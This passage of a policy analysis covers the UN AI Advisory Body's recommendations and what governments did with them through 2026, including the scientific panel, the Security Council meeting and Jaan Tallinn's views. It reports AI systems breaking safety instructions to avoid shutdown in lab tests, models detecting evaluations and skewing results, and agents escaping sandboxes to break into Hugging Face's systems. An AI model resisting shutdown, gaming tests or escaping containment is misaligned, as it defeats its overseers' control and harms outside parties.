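The idea of off-switches seems the most likely to have come from Tallinn, because few people outside AI safety ask for them. But the members wrote that they had based the 15 tasks on existing research and a comparison of nine governance initiatives, including the UK's AI Safety Summit, so any member or staff researcher could have found the idea there. The footnote on extinction is weaker evidence of his influence, because the statement it cites had hundreds of signatories and was an obvious choice.

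### Reactions

Guterres fully supported the recommendations, although they did not include the agency he had said he would favour. Gill told reporters at the launch that the Body did not think an agency was necessary for now, "but it’s not saying that we would never need something like that".

The co-rapporteurs presented the work as a success for international cooperation and focused mostly on benefits. Bremmer and Schaake (2024) wrote that they were "most enthusiastic" about ensuring that AI benefits everyone. They wanted the UN to align governments around the opportunities and challenges rather than compel them. They contrasted AI with climate change, where cutting emissions has real short-term costs, and called AI a rare transnational issue with "positive-sum solutions".

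Tallinn sees frontier AI as a race that no lab can stop alone, which is nearly the reverse of Bremmer and Schaake's account. Their account fits the sharing of useful models much better than it fits the problem he describes. They called AI safety a global public good, but in the article they proposed nothing that would slow a developer down.

Another member of the Body, the international lawyer Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez, also spoke of existential risk. She said in Silicon Republic's *UN AI body* that the biggest threats were autonomous weapons and other weaponised uses of AI, which without proper governance "pose existential risks to humanity". She was concerned with what people would do with AI in war, rather than with systems escaping their developers, so members did not all mean the same thing by the phrase.

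The advocacy group Global Partners Digital, which had supported the members' work throughout, was disappointed with the final report. Its paper *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) described the report as more of a "plug-in" than the ambitious intervention that the interim report had promised. The members had first said they would work out which functions the world needed and then design institutions to perform them. The group argued that they instead filled gaps in the existing patchwork.

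The group objected on human rights grounds and because it was concerned about a centralised, possibly opaque AI office. It was not complaining that frontier AI had been neglected, but one of its points would support that complaint well. It wanted the UN to build the capacity to monitor risks and harmonise standards before helping to widen access to AI. The Body proposed to start on all of these at once, and suggested that the fund pay for its first projects within six months of being set up.

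## What governments did with the recommendations, 2024 to 2026

Governments quickly took up two of the Body's seven recommendations, the scientific panel and the policy dialogue, but gave neither any authority over companies or states. Two years later, the UN Security Council was discussing loss of control over AI, and the US President was rejecting any international scheme to govern it.

### The Global Digital Compact and the 2025 resolution

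UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology, on 22 September 2024, three days after the final report came out. In it they agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, as CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* explains, but they did not create an agency. They also committed to promote AI literacy and "to identify and mitigate risks and to ensure human oversight of technology".

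Governments could not have negotiated the panel and the dialogue in three days, so they had presumably settled on both before they saw the final report. If the Body influenced them, it was probably through the interim report or conversations with Gill's office.

Working out the details took another 11 months. The UN General Assembly set them out in a resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country or employer. They write one report a year, plus shorter briefs on particular themes, all of which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel may therefore report that nobody knows how to control a certain kind of AI system, but it may not tell governments to ban it.

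The Body wanted governments to hold the dialogue twice a year, but the Assembly settled on once a year, for up to two days, alongside another UN meeting. The first of the dialogue's seven topics is the development of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but its overall purpose is to advance the Sustainable Development Goals and close digital divides. The Assembly did not mention risk thresholds or sharing information about serious incidents, which were the parts of the Body's proposal closest to Tallinn's concerns. Governments could still raise either under the topic of safe AI.

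Each dialogue ends with a summary by its two co-chairs, which nobody has to agree to. Mila, the Montreal research institute, expects the second dialogue to take place in New York in May 2027. That dialogue's co-chairs must also consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. These understandings will feed into a review of the Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when governments may also reconsider whether to keep the panel and the dialogue.

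Neither the panel nor the dialogue may deal with military AI. In a June 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), negotiators described only the Compact's commitments as non-military, but by the 17 July draft they had extended the limit to everything the panel and the dialogue do. The limit excludes autonomous weapons, the subject on which the Body had been firmest. Governments did not complete the treaty the Body wanted by 2026. In November 2026, at a UN conference in Geneva, they agreed to spend two years drafting rules and left open whether the rules would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

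The Assembly set stricter conflict-of-interest rules for the panel than the UN had set for the Body. Candidates must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests when nominated, and members must continue to disclose them. Someone with a stake in Anthropic could still apply but would have to declare it.

The resolution created none of the other five institutions that the Body recommended. The global fund was still a proposal in July 2026. Instead of creating a new AI office, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the panel and the dialogue "within existing resources and mandates".

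### The panel's first report

The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. None of the Body's 39 members sits on the panel. The panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*.

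Loss of control is much more prominent in the panel's report than in either of the Body's reports. In the executive summary, the panel wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems "are lacking", that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow their instructions, and that evidence of agents violating them is accumulating. This kind of risk had ranked near the bottom in the Body's Pulse Check two years earlier. The Pulse Check drew on different people and looked only a short way ahead, but AI companies had also since released agents that can browse the web, run code and operate whole computers.

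Some of the panel's evidence comes from laboratory tests in which AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Researchers often design such tests to provoke bad behaviour, so the results are a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary use. The panel argues more convincingly that good behaviour in a test is weak evidence that a model is safe, because leading models increasingly detect when they are being tested and can produce misleading results. Outsiders also struggle to check a model's safety, because developers design most of the tests themselves and government experts mainly see the data that developers choose to share.

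The panel also discussed AI that develops new AI, the threshold that worried Tallinn most in 2023. It cited a benchmark of AI research tasks on which agents beat human researchers at tasks of up to two hours but did worse at eight-hour tasks. It called those results a lower bound because models had improved since. Developers were reportedly using AI to write 75% of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, and the panel wrote that it makes loss of control more likely, because systems that might eventually outsmart people would be harder to control.

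Among misuse risks, the evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. The panel described an AI model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. With help from advanced models, Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Defenders made these discoveries, but attackers could use the same ability. The panel was less sure about biological weapons. It wrote that AI is gradually lowering the expertise needed to make dangerous agents, but that the extent of the risk, including that of a deliberate pandemic, remains poorly understood. The panel did not cover anything military.

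The findings are the panel's, not Bengio's own, despite his role. The panel reused the Body's disclaimer about broad agreement, including its apparent slip. The co-chairs spoke more freely in the United Nations press release (2026), where Ressa said the risks "to our species" were too high.

### Nobody took up the research on an agency

The Body had suggested that the scientific panel commission research on what should trigger the creation of an international AI agency. The panel did not do so in its first report. Its planned briefs cover the environment, child safety, how well existing rules work, and AI in fields such as space, the courts and financial markets. It came closest to proposing an institution when it called a UN platform for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option".

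The ban on prescriptive reports may partly explain this, though research on triggers need not end in a recommendation. The panel said it was ready to take on tasks set by member states, so a government that wanted the research could ask for it.

The first full dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments had launched it in New York the previous September, at one of several UN meetings on AI that Klare (2025) describes in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. They received the panel's report only five days before the Geneva meeting, which left little time to act on it, though Guterres had told them "do not wait" at the report's launch (UN News, 2026). *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act was still one of the few binding frameworks in force anywhere when the meeting opened.

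### The Security Council in September 2026

The discussion became less theoretical that summer. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from their sandboxes (closed test environments meant to keep them away from the outside world) and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. OpenAI's agents had also been involved in a May incident at RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had reached real outside systems during tests.

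On 23 September France, which held the Security Council presidency, convened a meeting on the risk of people losing control of advanced AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reported that it was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The speakers included Bengio and the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face.

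Bengio told ambassadors that the agents "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human", and called for governments to license frontier AI. The proposal was his own, because the panel is not allowed to make one. He also rejected the companies' argument that competition prevents them from slowing down: "They’ve told us they would slow down if they could. They can."

Tallinn has said that asking Anthropic's chief executive to stop would not work, because each lab fears that a worse one will overtake it. Bengio instead blames the companies' choices. The disagreement may not matter much in practice, because licensing would apply to every company in a country at once, and so would help whether competition keeps the labs from stopping or they are unwilling to stop.

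The companies asked for less. According to *Statement*, a response from FLI (Aguirre, 2026), the three executives called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. These proposals are fairly close to the standards exchange and voluntary sharing of incident reports that the Body recommended in 2024, and none of them would let anyone stop a training run.

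The same week, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI in a farewell address to world leaders. President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The American position matters more than one vote among 193 because the United States can veto any Security Council resolution and, by the panel's figures, had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, against 15% for China. An agency without American cooperation would have no access to most of what it was meant to inspect.

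### The Body's conditions for an agency

The final report named three conditions that might justify an agency: the prospect of uncontrollable or uncontainable AI, the deployment of untraceable systems, and signs of superintelligence. Neither Stanciuc nor Aguirre reports that anyone at the UN that week referred to these conditions, so connecting the speeches to them takes some interpretation.

Bengio comes close to saying that the first has been met. He told the Council that agents had escaped containment and that the dangers were "real and imminent". Aguirre, who runs FLI, went further and wrote that the companies "have already lost control of their products". The July agents were plainly uncontained for a while. It is less clear that they were uncontrollable, because a system that escapes its sandbox is still under control in an important sense if its developer can find it and switch it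 off. But the Body required only the "prospect" of such systems, and the summer's incidents and the panel's findings seem to meet that standard.

Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. Trump's objection is different, because a government can accept that AI might escape control and still refuse to let an international body regulate it.

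The incidents count somewhat against the second condition, since OpenAI confirmed the agents were its own. Tracing would be harder with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's knowledge. On superintelligence, the panel placed self-improving agents in the long-term part of its outlook, but Tallinn thinks AI is already speeding up its own development.

The Body also had a practical reason not to recommend an agency, since governments had little interest in one. The September declaration had 22 signatories, about a ninth of the UN's members, and was about a principle rather than an institution.

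### Tallinn since the Body ended

Tallinn returned to Steve Hsu's podcast in 2026. In the published outline of the episode, *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, the longest chapter covers the global AI race and runs 33 minutes. Another chapter, "Race Politics and Public Fear", runs 27 minutes. No chapter title mentions the UN, though Tallinn may have discussed it in one of those chapters.

In a December 2026 interview with the BBC's Laura Kuenssberg, Tallinn called for a moratorium on the further training of AI models while people go on using the existing ones (Webb, 2026, *Jaan Tallinn warns of extinction in the next few years*). He said that AI was already helping to build more capable AI, at an ever faster pace, and that this process "needs to stop". Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026) reports that he also warned that models could begin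 to improve themselves without human intervention.

The longer moratorium Tallinn now calls for is mostly what he wanted in 2023, when he signed the pause letter but would have preferred a longer pause. The press accounts mention neither an end date nor a minimum model size. Taken literally, a moratorium on all training would also cover the small models that the Body hoped would help farmers, but he probably meant only frontier AI, which is what his reasoning is about.

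Tallinn concedes more by leaving existing models in use in 2026 than he did in 2023, because those models now include agents that have broken into other companies' systems, whereas GPT-4 mostly answered questions. A moratorium on training would prevent further training from making these agents more capable, but it wouldn't limit what they can already do.

Tallinn thinks that governments are more aware of the danger than they were but "still like nowhere", and that none has grasped what will happen in the next few years unless it acts. As an example of progress, he cited the Trump administration's decision to block the release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models, according to The Brussels Times' *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction due to AI* (2026). He was probably referring to June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most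 advanced models. The models were available again within three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

The example goes against his financial interest, since he owns part of Anthropic. Webb reports that the company's shares were first listed about two weeks before the interview. If so, he should find it easier to sell his shares and spend the money on safety work, which partly answers the worry that it would be locked up when most needed. But early investors often have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell.

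Tallinn does not appear to have commented in public on the panel, the dialogue or the Security Council meeting. Aguirre responded to the UN's September debates for FLI, asking each country to license AI companies, hold them liable and halt work on self-improving AI. He did not ask for a UN agency, and Tallinn does not appear to have done so either, judging from press accounts of the BBC interview.
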